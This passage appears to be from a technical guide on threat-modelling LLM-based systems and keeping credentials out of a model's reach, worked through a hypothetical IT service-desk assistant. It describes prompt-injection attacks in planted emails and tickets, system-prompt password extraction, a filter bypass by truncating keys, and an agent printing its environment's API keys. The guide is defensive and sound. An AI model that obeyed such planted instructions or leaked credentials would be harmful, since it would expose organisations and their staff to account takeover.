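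MITRE's staff have used the catalogue to look for steps that many attacks share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how they mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques would interrupt several attacks. MITRE (2026) has also developed scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, so a team can try an attack from the catalogue on its own system.

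### Versions of STRIDE for AI

At least two frameworks are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published one in 2021 that examines the assets involved in collecting data, training a model and deploying it. Their framework suits organisations that build models, but the service desk's owner rents one.

The newer framework, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), gives each STRIDE category an AI meaning. Tampering becomes poisoning training data, information disclosure becomes recovering personal data that a model has memorised, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing safety training. These are real threats, but they are poor substitutes for the original categories, because a team that read "information disclosure" this way would look for secrets in the model's training data and could miss the password in its system prompt.

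In the framework's own case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot, built on the small model Llama 3 8B, that took customers' emails into its context. A planted email led it to announce that it had made the sender an administrator and to print a list of users and passwords. In traditional terms, these are elevation of privilege and information disclosure. But the paper describes no tool that could change accounts, so the chatbot may only have claimed to promote the sender, and it may have invented the passwords too.

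*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six original categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and interference with a model's reasoning. It suits the service desk better because it keeps the old questions. It also automates the analysis by having three models that can read images each examine a data flow diagram and list the threats. A fourth model then combines their lists into one.

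The image-reading models were trained on about 1,200 diagrams, which a program had generated along with their threats. Good results on similar diagrams would not prove that the system can find threats in a real company's untidy diagram. Even if the system read a diagram perfectly, it would miss any password the diagram left out. Automation could still help people repeat the analysis after each change, when they are most tempted to skip it.

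MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers instead of starting from categories of threat. The layers run from the underlying model up to the wider collection of agents and users the system deals with, and analysts look for what could go wrong in each layer and between them. This might help a company with dozens of cooperating agents. For an assistant with one model and a few tools, analysts can already find most of the same threats with the data flow diagram.

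The newest aid is PHANTOM-B, from July 2026. Shostack (2026) designed it as a counterpart to STRIDE for the parts of a system that use a language model. STRIDE still covers the system as a whole. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack intends them as reminders to help people find specific threats, so a team need not worry about which letter a threat belongs under.

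Anthropomorphisation, or treating a model as a person, is an unusual item for a security checklist, but it describes the original mistake with the staff chatbot well. Whoever wrote "never reveal the password" expected the model to respond as a conscientious employee would. Shostack suggests that such an instruction might even make the forbidden output more likely. The tests by Zheng and colleagues support this only slightly, since an order to keep the system prompt secret made Claude Opus 4.5 a little more likely to reveal it but helped a little on average.

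In PHANTOM-B, the letter for over-reliance leads a team to consider misuse of credentials, because a model can do whatever its credentials allow. Disclosure of credentials gets less attention. The list includes a question about which data the model can access and where that data could end up, but credentials have no letter of their own, and missing security engineering is a catch-all category. A team could work through all eight letters without asking what is in the system prompt. Shostack deliberately left out defences because they change faster than the threats do.

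Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use, and ATLAS as hard on both counts. The contrast is believable, since PHANTOM-B has eight reminders and ATLAS has 84 techniques, but Shostack invented PHANTOM-B and sells training in threat modelling. He gives MAESTRO the worst rating for ease of learning because it does not follow the four questions he promotes. He did not evaluate the threats MAESTRO finds, so this rating does not show how well it works.

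### Three methods tried on one company

Few people have tested whether such methods find the right threats in a real system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did so with a small or medium-sized company whose software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The diagram of the system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. As with the service desk, outsiders write much of what the model reads.

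The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, screened 337 papers and found eight that described suitable methods. They chose three, all published in 2024. The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework lists STRIDE threats for data, models, environments and processes. ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and uses software to suggest threats from ATLAS and another public collection.

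They applied each method to the four processes that used AI and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. The table adds each risk's rank in the 2026 edition.

| OWASP risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Found | Found | Found |
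| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 7 | 8 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
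| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Found | Found | Found |

Of the nine risks that applied, AIaaS found three and the other two methods found four each. All three methods found sensitive information disclosure, but none found system prompt leakage or excessive agency. A company that relied on them could therefore have known about the general risk of leaks without knowing to check the system prompt for a password or to review the permissions of the model's service account.

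Labelling may partly explain the gap over system prompts. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* includes security credentials, so a careful analyst could have used that risk to identify the threat to the password. Shostack regards prompt leakage as just one case of STRIDE's information disclosure. The researchers also counted only clear matches, which would tend to lower the scores.

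The methods' failure to find excessive agency is harder to explain, since none of the risks they did find concerns how much a model is allowed to do. The researchers marked only vector weaknesses as not applicable, which suggests they thought excessive agency applied, although the company's system mainly writes reports and may have had less of it to find than the service desk would.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, scored highest on all seven measures, including the effort of regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, such as staff trusting a model's output too readily. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not on its own have spotted data leaking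 through cloud services. The developers wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the ticketing system they already used. This suggests that a modest checklist built into existing tools may get more use than a thorough method in a separate document.

These results come from one company and one system. The developers had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP risks, and other people might have matched them differently. The methods also date from 2024, before many companies gave models tools and accounts, so the study can't show whether ASTRIDE or PHANTOM-B would do better. The easiest remedy is probably to check a finished threat model against both current OWASP lists for missing risks.

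### Impact, likelihood and their product

A finished list might contain forty threats, and a company can't simply take their order from published rankings. Improper output handling is last on OWASP's 2026 list, yet it covers chat windows that automatically fetch whatever a model's answer links to, which is how EchoLeak got data out. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and gives each threat a severity level, but it also analyses how the danger depends on design choices, such as which resources a model can reach and where its input comes from.

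The usual way for a company to rank its own threats is to score the likelihood and the impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

R = L × I

In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's version, a score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and 5 or less is low. Suppose the service desk's owner thinks that an attacker taking over an administrator's account would be catastrophic but very unlikely. That threat scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is low. If the assistant often sends people the wrong wiki page, a minor nuisance, that might score 4 × 2 = 8, which is medium, so the company would deal with the wiki pages first.

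In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft argued in February 2026 against ranking threats by likelihood multiplied by impact. A fault that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide, so multiplying a severe impact by a small likelihood makes the threat seem less serious than it is. Microsoft would instead set priorities by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls because people can't keep up with them, while rare but severe ones can go to a person for review.

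The argument from scale is weaker for a single company. At 2,000 model calls a day, the service desk would meet a one-in-a-million fault about once every 500 days. But attackers search for inputs that cause faults and reuse them, rather than waiting for faults to occur at random.

The STRIDE-AI case study shows how a product can mislead even at a small scale. The researchers tried 50 attacking prompts three times each, then stripped the formatting from retrieved documents, marked the emails as outside content and tried again. The success rate fell from 80 to 15 per cent. They cut the likelihood score from 4 to 2, which took the risk from 20, or critical, to 10, or medium. Yet if each attempt has a 15 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them succeed with a chance of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. (The rates are rough anyway. The paper gives 85 per cent for one group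 of 30 trials, which would be 25 and a half successes.)

Multiplying impact by likelihood gives a sensible estimate of the expected loss when impact is in pounds and likelihood is a chance per year. The trouble comes from the five-point scales. Going from 1 to 5 might mean going from once a century to every day for likelihood, but from a few pounds to the loss of the business for impact. People also tend to score the chance that one attempt works, when they need the chance that at least one attempt works over a year.

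Under Microsoft's rule of ranking threats by impact alone, a team that rates a dozen threats as catastrophic would still have to consider likelihood and cost to decide which to fix first. The rule is still safer for administrator credentials, because it stops a guess about likelihood from pushing the worst outcome down the list. The service desk's owner would put both the disclosure of an administrator's password and the misuse of the reset tool at the top. Genuine requests to reset an administrator's account are rare, so a person could approve each one without much delay.

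Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what a system should never do. For the service desk, an obvious example would be resetting an administrator's account based only on an email, which the team can rule out without scoring it.

### An attack tree with numbers

To estimate how likely a bad outcome is, a team has to consider all the ways it could happen. An attack tree sets these out, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching below. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node.

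In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built trees for a medical assistant, with three attacker goals at the top: interfering with treatment, leaking patients' records and making the system unavailable. For each attack, they set out what must already be true, what the attacker does and what harm follows. This showed that some attacks shared a cause. Hidden instructions and a poisoned knowledge base, for example, both depended on the system accepting outside content without cleaning it, so fixing that weakness would hinder both.

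Suppose an attacker wants to take over an administrator's account through the service desk assistant, and somebody has pasted an administrator's password into the assistant's system prompt, as happened with the staff chatbot. The attacker could get the model to print the password, or plant a ticket that makes the assistant reset an administrator's account. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

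| Route | What has to happen | Invented chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt | The model prints the password | 0.001 for each try |
| Planted ticket | The hidden text reaches the model intact | 0.3 |
| Planted ticket | The model follows it and requests the reset | 0.2, if the text arrives |
| Planted ticket | The new temporary password reaches the attacker | 0.5, if the reset happens |

A chance of one in a thousand sounds small, but an attacker with a program can make 1,000 tries in an afternoon. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

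1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The planted ticket is an AND node, so its chances multiply:

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

The top of the tree is an OR node. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the overall chance of success is

1 − (0.37 × 0.97) ≈ 0.64

Taking the password out of the context removes the direct route and cuts the figure from 64 per cent to 3. Blocking the planted ticket but leaving the password there would only cut it to 63. The tree makes this difference obvious, but a list of scored threats might not.

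Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk by its most plausible path instead of combining the paths. Combining them would make almost no difference here because one path dominates. It would matter more if an attacker had five independent paths, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. Their method would score that risk at 20 per cent, but the chance that at least one path worked would be about 67 per cent.

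The 3 per cent is for a single ticket, but an attacker can send fifty. If the tickets were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 78 per cent. But they might not be independent. If the mail system always strips out hidden text, all fifty will fail for the same reason.

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful for direct prompts. A model tends to respond in similar ways to similar requests, so 1,000 variations on one idea are much less likely to produce a success than 1,000 independent tries. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has a weakness, that each try succeeds with probability 0.002 if it does, and that no try can succeed otherwise. The average probability of success per try is still 0.001, but the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the tries were independent.

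The two routes may also be connected, since a model that readily follows strangers' instructions makes both easier. This hardly affects the chance that at least one works, which is between 63 and 66 per cent however closely they are connected.

Attackers who adapt raise the figures, probably by much more than repetition lowers them. A team usually estimates the chance of success per try by running a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker reads each refusal and changes the next attempt. If an attacker learns enough from 100 failures to raise the chance from 0.001 to 0.01, success within the next 900 tries is almost certain. Something like this happened in tests by Serpa and colleagues, whose attacking program often succeeded where earlier methods had failed. Attackers also share what works, so the next one may succeed on the first try.

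The same problem affects the 0.2 in the planted-ticket route, because the real figure may be much higher for an attacker who has practised on the same product. But once the password is out of the context and the model has no other way to read it, an attacker has practically no chance of getting the model to print it, however many times they try and however much they learn from each attempt.

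## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

Even when the administrator's password is kept out of the context, the service-desk assistant needs a way to log in to the directory and reset accounts. The usual solution is a credential broker, a separate program that logs in on the model's behalf. The broker gets each credential from a vault, a store that encrypts credentials, releases them only to approved programs and records every release. The model can request a reset but never receives a password or key that it could print.

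*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) follows a leaked credential through five stages: someone introduces it, copies spread, an attack or error triggers its release or misuse, it authorises something harmful, and it keeps working elsewhere. With a broker, the credential never enters the context, so copies can't end up in the model's logs or memory. But the agent can still request a harmful action that the broker permits.

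### A brokered call, step by step

Suppose an employee with the username p.shah is locked out.

1. The model outputs a request that names an action and an account: reset p.shah.
2. The assistant's software sends this to the broker with the ticket number and proof of which program is calling. The software adds both itself, so the model can't alter them.
3. The broker checks the request against a written policy. It might check that this program may request resets, that p.shah is an ordinary staff account and that nobody has already reset it today. If any check fails, the call ends here.
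4. The broker fetches the service account's credential from the vault.
5. It logs in to the directory and starts the reset.
6. It returns a short result, such as "reset link sent", and records the request and the outcome.

The model must not be able to choose where the broker sends the credential, or an attacker could have it sent to their own server. *CapSeal*, a prototype broker by Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), therefore fixes the destination, the type of request and the form of its contents in advance. It checks each request against these rules before using the credential, and rejects any that breaks them.

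The last step needs care too, because a tool's output can contain secrets. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 add-ons for agents and traced 73.5 per cent of the credential vulnerabilities to debugging messages that the surrounding software had copied into the context. A broker that searches the output for anything that looks like a key can miss some. In a test on Claude Code, Microsoft got round such a filter by leaving off the key's first characters. It is safer for the broker to discard the output and return one of a few fixed replies.

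### Tests of brokers

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, in September 2026. Code running in the company's sandbox could name a connection, such as GitHub, and the broker added the credential outside the sandbox. The researchers searched the code's environment variables, outgoing requests and files likely to contain credentials. They also had the code contact three websites that send back whatever they receive. All 16 checks had the intended result. GitHub accepted the code's request, and the credential did not appear anywhere they looked. They did not test redirects, which can carry a request to a different site, or try to break into the broker.

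Another connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that somebody has to configure and test every connection separately, which adds to the engineering work.

Jin and colleagues compared their prototype broker with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. In tests with prompts designed to extract an API key, both of those systems leaked it every time and the broker never did. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the 100 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often a good model would leak a key in practice. The broker's zero rate is easier to trust because the agent had no key to reveal.

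The researchers also tried to get the agents to misuse credentials, for example by sending an authenticated request to the wrong server. These attempts failed on all three systems, so the experiment does not show that the broker reduces misuse.

Jin's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to a command on a remote server, while a single model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, according to *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026). The broker ran on the same machine as the agent. A vault elsewhere on the network would take longer, but an employee waiting for a reply would probably not notice.

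### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Credentials can still leak from the broker or from the systems it calls, so their lifetime and permissions matter. Many login systems can issue tokens that expire after a few minutes. A credential stolen at a random point in its lifetime works for another half of that lifetime on average, which is five minutes for a ten-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day key. The prompt thief whom Dragos caught tested some keys within hours, by which time a ten-minute token would have expired, though an automated attack could be much faster.

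*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary API key or token can use it. Its recommendations include tokens that work for only one service and a technique called DPoP, which ties a token to a private key so that a copied token can't be used without the key.

A token can also carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action it permits. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) illustrates their main weakness with a bank transfer. A scope can allow an agent to make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Similarly, a scope for resetting passwords doesn't specify whose passwords the agent may reset. A newer standard lets a token include such details, but then every reset needs its own authorisation. Having the broker check the account name is simpler for the service desk.

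Narrow permissions can also block legitimate work. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), software predicted which tools each user's request would need and blocked the others. This cut the attacks' success rate by about 93 per cent, but at least 15 per cent of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the software had left out. The security figures come from replayed runs of an older agent, on which 45.7 per cent of attacks worked without the defence. In a small trial with a newer agent, no attack worked even without it. The service desk has only a few kinds of task, so a handwritten list of allowed tools would probably block much less legitimate work.

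### Acting with the user's rights

With a shared service account, the assistant has the same rights when handling every ticket, whoever sent it. It could instead act with the rights of the person it is helping, as OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends for retrieval.

Companies can arrange this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that developers who apply OAuth to agents without adapting it tend to end up with an agent that reuses the user's own token, or with a broad key that never changes. An extension called token exchange addresses the first problem by giving the agent a new token instead of the user's.

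For a wiki search, the employee first logs in to the assistant's chat page. The assistant's software sends the resulting token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and requests a new one for the wiki. The new token identifies the employee and can name the assistant, in a field that *HDP* (2026) describes as showing who is acting on whose behalf. The wiki can then apply the employee's permissions and log both names.

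Ideally, the rights R that the assistant has during a task would be

R = U ∩ A ∩ T

where U is everything the user may do, A is everything the assistant may ever do, and T is what the task requires. Only actions in all three sets are allowed. Token exchange does not guarantee this. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a program can request and receive wider rights than an intermediary in the chain had. The company has to configure its authorisation server to refuse such requests.

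Delegation helps least when the user is an administrator, because U then includes almost everything. A common remedy is to give administrators ordinary accounts for everyday work, including conversations with the assistant. When they need to change a server or another administrator's account, they request extra rights that expire after perhaps half an hour. NIST calls this just-in-time access and notes that it is still far from universal. Waiting for these rights can delay an urgent repair, so companies often keep an emergency account as well. The emergency password on the service desk's wiki was probably created for this purpose, and it should be in the vault.

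Agents also need identities of their own. NIST warns that an agent that borrows a person's credentials leaves nobody able to tell which of them did what, a problem that Defra found in the logs of the Azure DevOps server. With its own account, an agent's actions appear under its own name, and the company can shut it down without locking out an employee. The cost is another set of accounts for somebody to track and retire. Official guidance is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for a NIST project on the subject, is still inviting comments. (SI stands for super intelligence, which here just means AI.)

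### The Model Context Protocol in 2026

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes many of these ideas. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), when a program contacts a protected tool server without a token, the server refuses and directs it to an authorisation server. The user logs in and approves access, and the program receives a token that only that tool server should accept. The program adds the token to each request itself, so the model doesn't need to see it.

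If the tool server then contacts another system, such as the staff directory, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token and forbids it to pass on the one it received. Passing on that token could make the directory's log show the wrong program as the source of a request, as the protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains. The rules also recommend short-lived tokens.

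Programs should start with few scopes. If a program needs more for an action, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the program requests a new token. This resembles temporary elevation, but the program is supposed to request its old scopes along with the new one, so its rights tend to grow during a long task. If neither the server's refusal nor anything else specifies which scopes the program needs, it requests every scope on the server's published list. The guidance defends this as convenient for general-purpose programs, which can't determine what they will need, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever wrote the list.

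A company may not want each employee to approve each tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The employee logs in once, and the program sends proof of that login to the identity provider. If company policy allows the employee to use the server, the identity provider issues a special token, which the program exchanges for one that the server accepts. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. When someone leaves, the company can withdraw access in one place, although a token already issued might work until it expires.

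Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation in the July version and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. Companies may therefore be able to handle much of the authorisation with their existing login systems.

The larger problem is adoption, since authorisation is optional in the protocol. Under the protocol's rules, servers that run on the user's own machine should take credentials from the environment instead. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers, 88 per cent of which needed credentials. Just over half relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth.

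### The redesigned password reset

Delegation doesn't work for the reset itself, because an employee who is locked out can't log in to prove who they are. They may not be able to use their work email either, so the ticket might come from a colleague or a private address. The broker has to accept requests from people whose identity it can't check, and make sure that only the account's owner gets access.

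It sends a reset link to the phone number in the staff records, which neither the model nor the ticket can change. The old password keeps working until someone uses the link to choose a new one.

| Part of the system | Access before | Access after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Can request a reset of any account and read the new temporary password | Can request a reset of an ordinary staff account and read only whether the link went out |
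| Assistant's software | Holds the service account's lasting credential | Holds a ten-minute token that works only with the broker |
| Service account | Has administrator rights over the whole directory | Can start resets for ordinary staff accounts |
| Wiki search | Returns any page that the assistant's account can open | Returns pages that a logged-in employee may open, or general help pages for an emailed ticket |
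| Administrators' accounts | The assistant can reset them | Another administrator resets them, using temporary rights |

The directory and the broker should both enforce the limit on ordinary accounts. If the service account kept its old rights, a mistake in the broker's policy could expose every administrator.

The company loses some convenience. People who email the help address get less specific answers than people who log in, and anyone whose phone number is out of date has to see the IT staff in person. Somebody also has to move the emergency password into the vault and delete it from the wiki, because the broker doesn't protect credentials that people have left in documents.

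### Misuse that the broker still allows

Suppose a stranger's email contains hidden text that makes the model request a reset for p.shah, who is not locked out. The request comes from an approved program and concerns an ordinary account that nobody has reset today. It passes every check, so the broker sends the link.

In most cases p.shah receives a puzzling text message and ignores it. But an attacker who has taken over p.shah's phone number can use the link, and one who rings up pretending to be from IT may persuade p.shah to read it out. The attack tree for the old design gave a planted ticket a 3 per cent chance of success, including a 50 per cent chance that the new password would reach the attacker. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting the link, which is again an invented figure, the product becomes

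0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or 0.06 per cent, for an ordinary account. For an administrator's account the broker refuses the request, provided that its list of administrators is correct. Someone promoted last week might still be on the list as ordinary staff.

An attacker could also make the assistant send reset links to hundreds of employees. The company can cap resets per hour, but the cap might delay real requests on the first morning after a holiday, when many people have forgotten their passwords.

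Checks outside the model are much better at stopping requests that the policy forbids. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 900 attacks on a system with such checks. The system rejected 750 on arrival and blocked another 67 when the model tried to delete a file without permission. In the other 83, the model attempted nothing privileged. The system completed 121 of 150 legitimate tasks for which it had the right permissions. These results don't apply to p.shah's unwanted reset, which the policy allows.

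Agents can be easy to manipulate within their permissions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two agent designs. On average, 79 per cent of attacks succeeded against agents that planned first and 91 per cent against agents that decided as they went along. The newer agent in the least-privilege trial resisted every attack, so these rates are not universal, but it faced different attacks.

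Kenney and colleagues rate the effect of their company's broker on misuse as small, though they might be expected to promote it. They score each risk as likelihood times impact. With the broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements. The reasoning is sound, because a token that can change data can still do so when a broker holds it.

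The broker is also an attractive target, as the attack on the LiteLLM gateway showed. Jin and colleagues assume that no attacker fully controls the broker's machine. Anyone who did could read the credentials from its memory.

### Coding agents

The service desk's credentials can be kept on a server that the model has no access to, but a coding agent usually runs under a developer's own account, on a machine where keys may have accumulated for years. A credential broker gives little protection if the agent can find the same key in a file on that machine.

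*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the commands Claude Code runs inherit any secrets in its environment, even when sandboxed. It also says that a written instruction not to read secrets states a preference but does not enforce it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that file access logs do not record reads of environment variables.

It is easy to leave API keys in an agent's environment by mistake. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of the boundaries that coding agents respect, describes an error in its own test setup that left four companies' keys in every agent's environment. In one run, an agent listed its environment and printed all four.

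*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends removing the agent's own key, and any variable whose name suggests a secret, from the environment of every command. A command that needs a token must then get it through explicit approval. Developers can test this by planting a fake secret and checking that commands can't read it. Filters that rely on names and patterns still have gaps. According to the handbook, one of Claude Code's controls leaves GitHub tokens in place and misses secrets that don't look like secrets.

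Deciding which files an agent can read is harder, because a project's settings file often contains the database password that the program needs to run. An agent that can read the file may be tricked by planted text into leaking the password, but blocking access stops some ordinary work. A sandbox may not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, as Microsoft found with Claude Code, so the agent may still be able to read the password.

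A company can avoid much of this by moving agents off developers' machines. Maiti designed such a system for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, after an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file. Each agent would run in a sandboxed container beside a small broker, which would add the keys to the agent's requests and send those requests only to approved sites. Maiti writes that this eliminates that class of exposure, but in March 2026 the company was still moving to the new design, so its effect was unproven. The sandbox added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed file reading by 20 to 40 per cent. Both delays were small compared with the time the model took.

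Developers also have to change how they work. Many let an agent use their login to remote servers. Jin's broker doesn't allow this and instead runs a short list of approved commands itself. This is safer but makes unfamiliar faults harder to diagnose. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) still lists brokered credentials for coding agents as an open research problem.

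A developer can give a coding agent keys that work only on test systems and expire the same day. Administrators should run coding agents from a separate account on a machine that holds none of their administrative credentials, because a program that escapes the sandbox can read every file the account can read.

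## Filters and model training against injected instructions

The broker keeps the administrator's password away from the service-desk assistant, but a stranger's email can still get the model to request an unwanted reset. The company can try to prevent this by labelling or scanning the model's input, choosing a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and scanning its output.

| Defence | What goes in | What comes out | Typical errors | Cost |
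| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking | A ticket, document or tool result | The same text, labelled as data | The model obeys the text anyway, or ignores instructions it needs | A few extra tokens |
| Input classifier | A ticket, document or tool result | A score, which decides whether the text reaches the model | Misses unusual wording; blocks ordinary emails | An extra check on every text, and staff time for false alarms |
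| Instruction-ranking training | Examples of conflicting instructions | A model that usually follows the higher-ranking one | Obeys text that arrives with too high a rank; mistakes harmless text for an attack | High for the developer, low for the customer |
| Output scanner | Replies and tool requests | The same text, blocked or with suspected credentials blanked out | Misses disguised secrets; flags harmless codes | A short delay, and upkeep of patterns or lists |

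Filters and model training make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out, because a language model always processes instructions and data as one sequence.

### Marking untrusted text

The assistant's software can put a label before and after each ticket, and the system prompt can tell the model to treat anything between the labels only as material to work on. A stronger version marks the text throughout, for instance by putting an unusual character between the words. Microsoft calls its way of isolating untrusted text "spotlighting". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company uses it alongside hardened system prompts and a product called Prompt Shields.

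Marking adds almost no overhead, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other defences. The STRIDE-AI case study, for example, marked emails and stripped the formatting from retrieved documents at the same time.

In an essay that Willison quotes, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan object that attackers can include the labels in their own text. An email might contain a copy of the closing label, so that the text after it seems to be outside the ticket. The company can prevent this by generating a new random label for each ticket. The model may still follow an instruction inside the labels, though, because the labels are only more text.

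The company also can't tell the model to ignore every instruction it retrieves. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents sometimes need instructions from outside. A tool's documentation, for example, is supposed to change how an agent behaves. Similarly, the assistant retrieves the service desk's wiki page about lockouts in order to follow it. The company could give wiki pages a more trusted label than tickets, but only if it also limits who can edit the wiki.

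### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

An input classifier processes each text before the main model does and scores how likely the text is to contain an attack. The company sets a threshold, and the software blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine tickets.

Classifiers miss attacks that don't resemble the examples they learned from, as EchoLeak showed. Schneier and Raghavan add that a separate model doubles the attack surface. Their concern is reasonable if the classifier is a language model, because the attacker's text might manipulate it too.

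False alarms cause more trouble than their rate suggests, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. These numbers are invented, but the filter would be a good one. Out of a million messages, it would produce these results:

| | Attacks | Harmless messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
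| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one. The chance that a flagged message is really an attack is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or just under 1 per cent. At 500 tickets a day, the service desk would have five false alarms a day and one real attack every 20 days. Whoever reviews the alarms would open about a hundred innocent emails for each malicious one, and might well have stopped reading them carefully by then.

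Catching every attack would hardly change the ratio of false alarms to true ones. To bring it down to one to one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Passing flagged messages to a second, equally good filter would achieve about the same ratio and still catch 98 per cent of attacks. But these figures hold only if the filters make unrelated mistakes, and two classifiers trained on similar examples probably make similar ones.

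The company can also reduce the work that false alarms create. If the software withholds the reset tool from the model when a ticket is flagged, nobody has to review the alarm, but about five people a day have to wait for IT staff. That delay may be acceptable for resets, but it would be harder to accept in a coding tool that developers use all day.

Anthropic has faced a similar choice with its filters against misuse of its models for hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

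### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a document. They now use automated attackers to produce much of the training material. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models, partly because its latest models had already mastered the common tests.

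1. The attacking model writes a text, such as an email, that tries to redirect an agent.
2. The model in training works on a legitimate task with that text in its context.
3. The developer's software rewards the attacker if the agent was redirected, and rewards the agent if it ignored the planted instruction and finished the task.
4. The developer updates the models and repeats the process with new attacks.

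Rewarding the agent for finishing its task is important because a model that stopped work whenever it encountered an instruction in a document would resist every such attack but could not run a service desk.

The developer pays for most of the training. A customer benefits by choosing the trained model, but can't inspect the training and has to test the model again whenever it changes.

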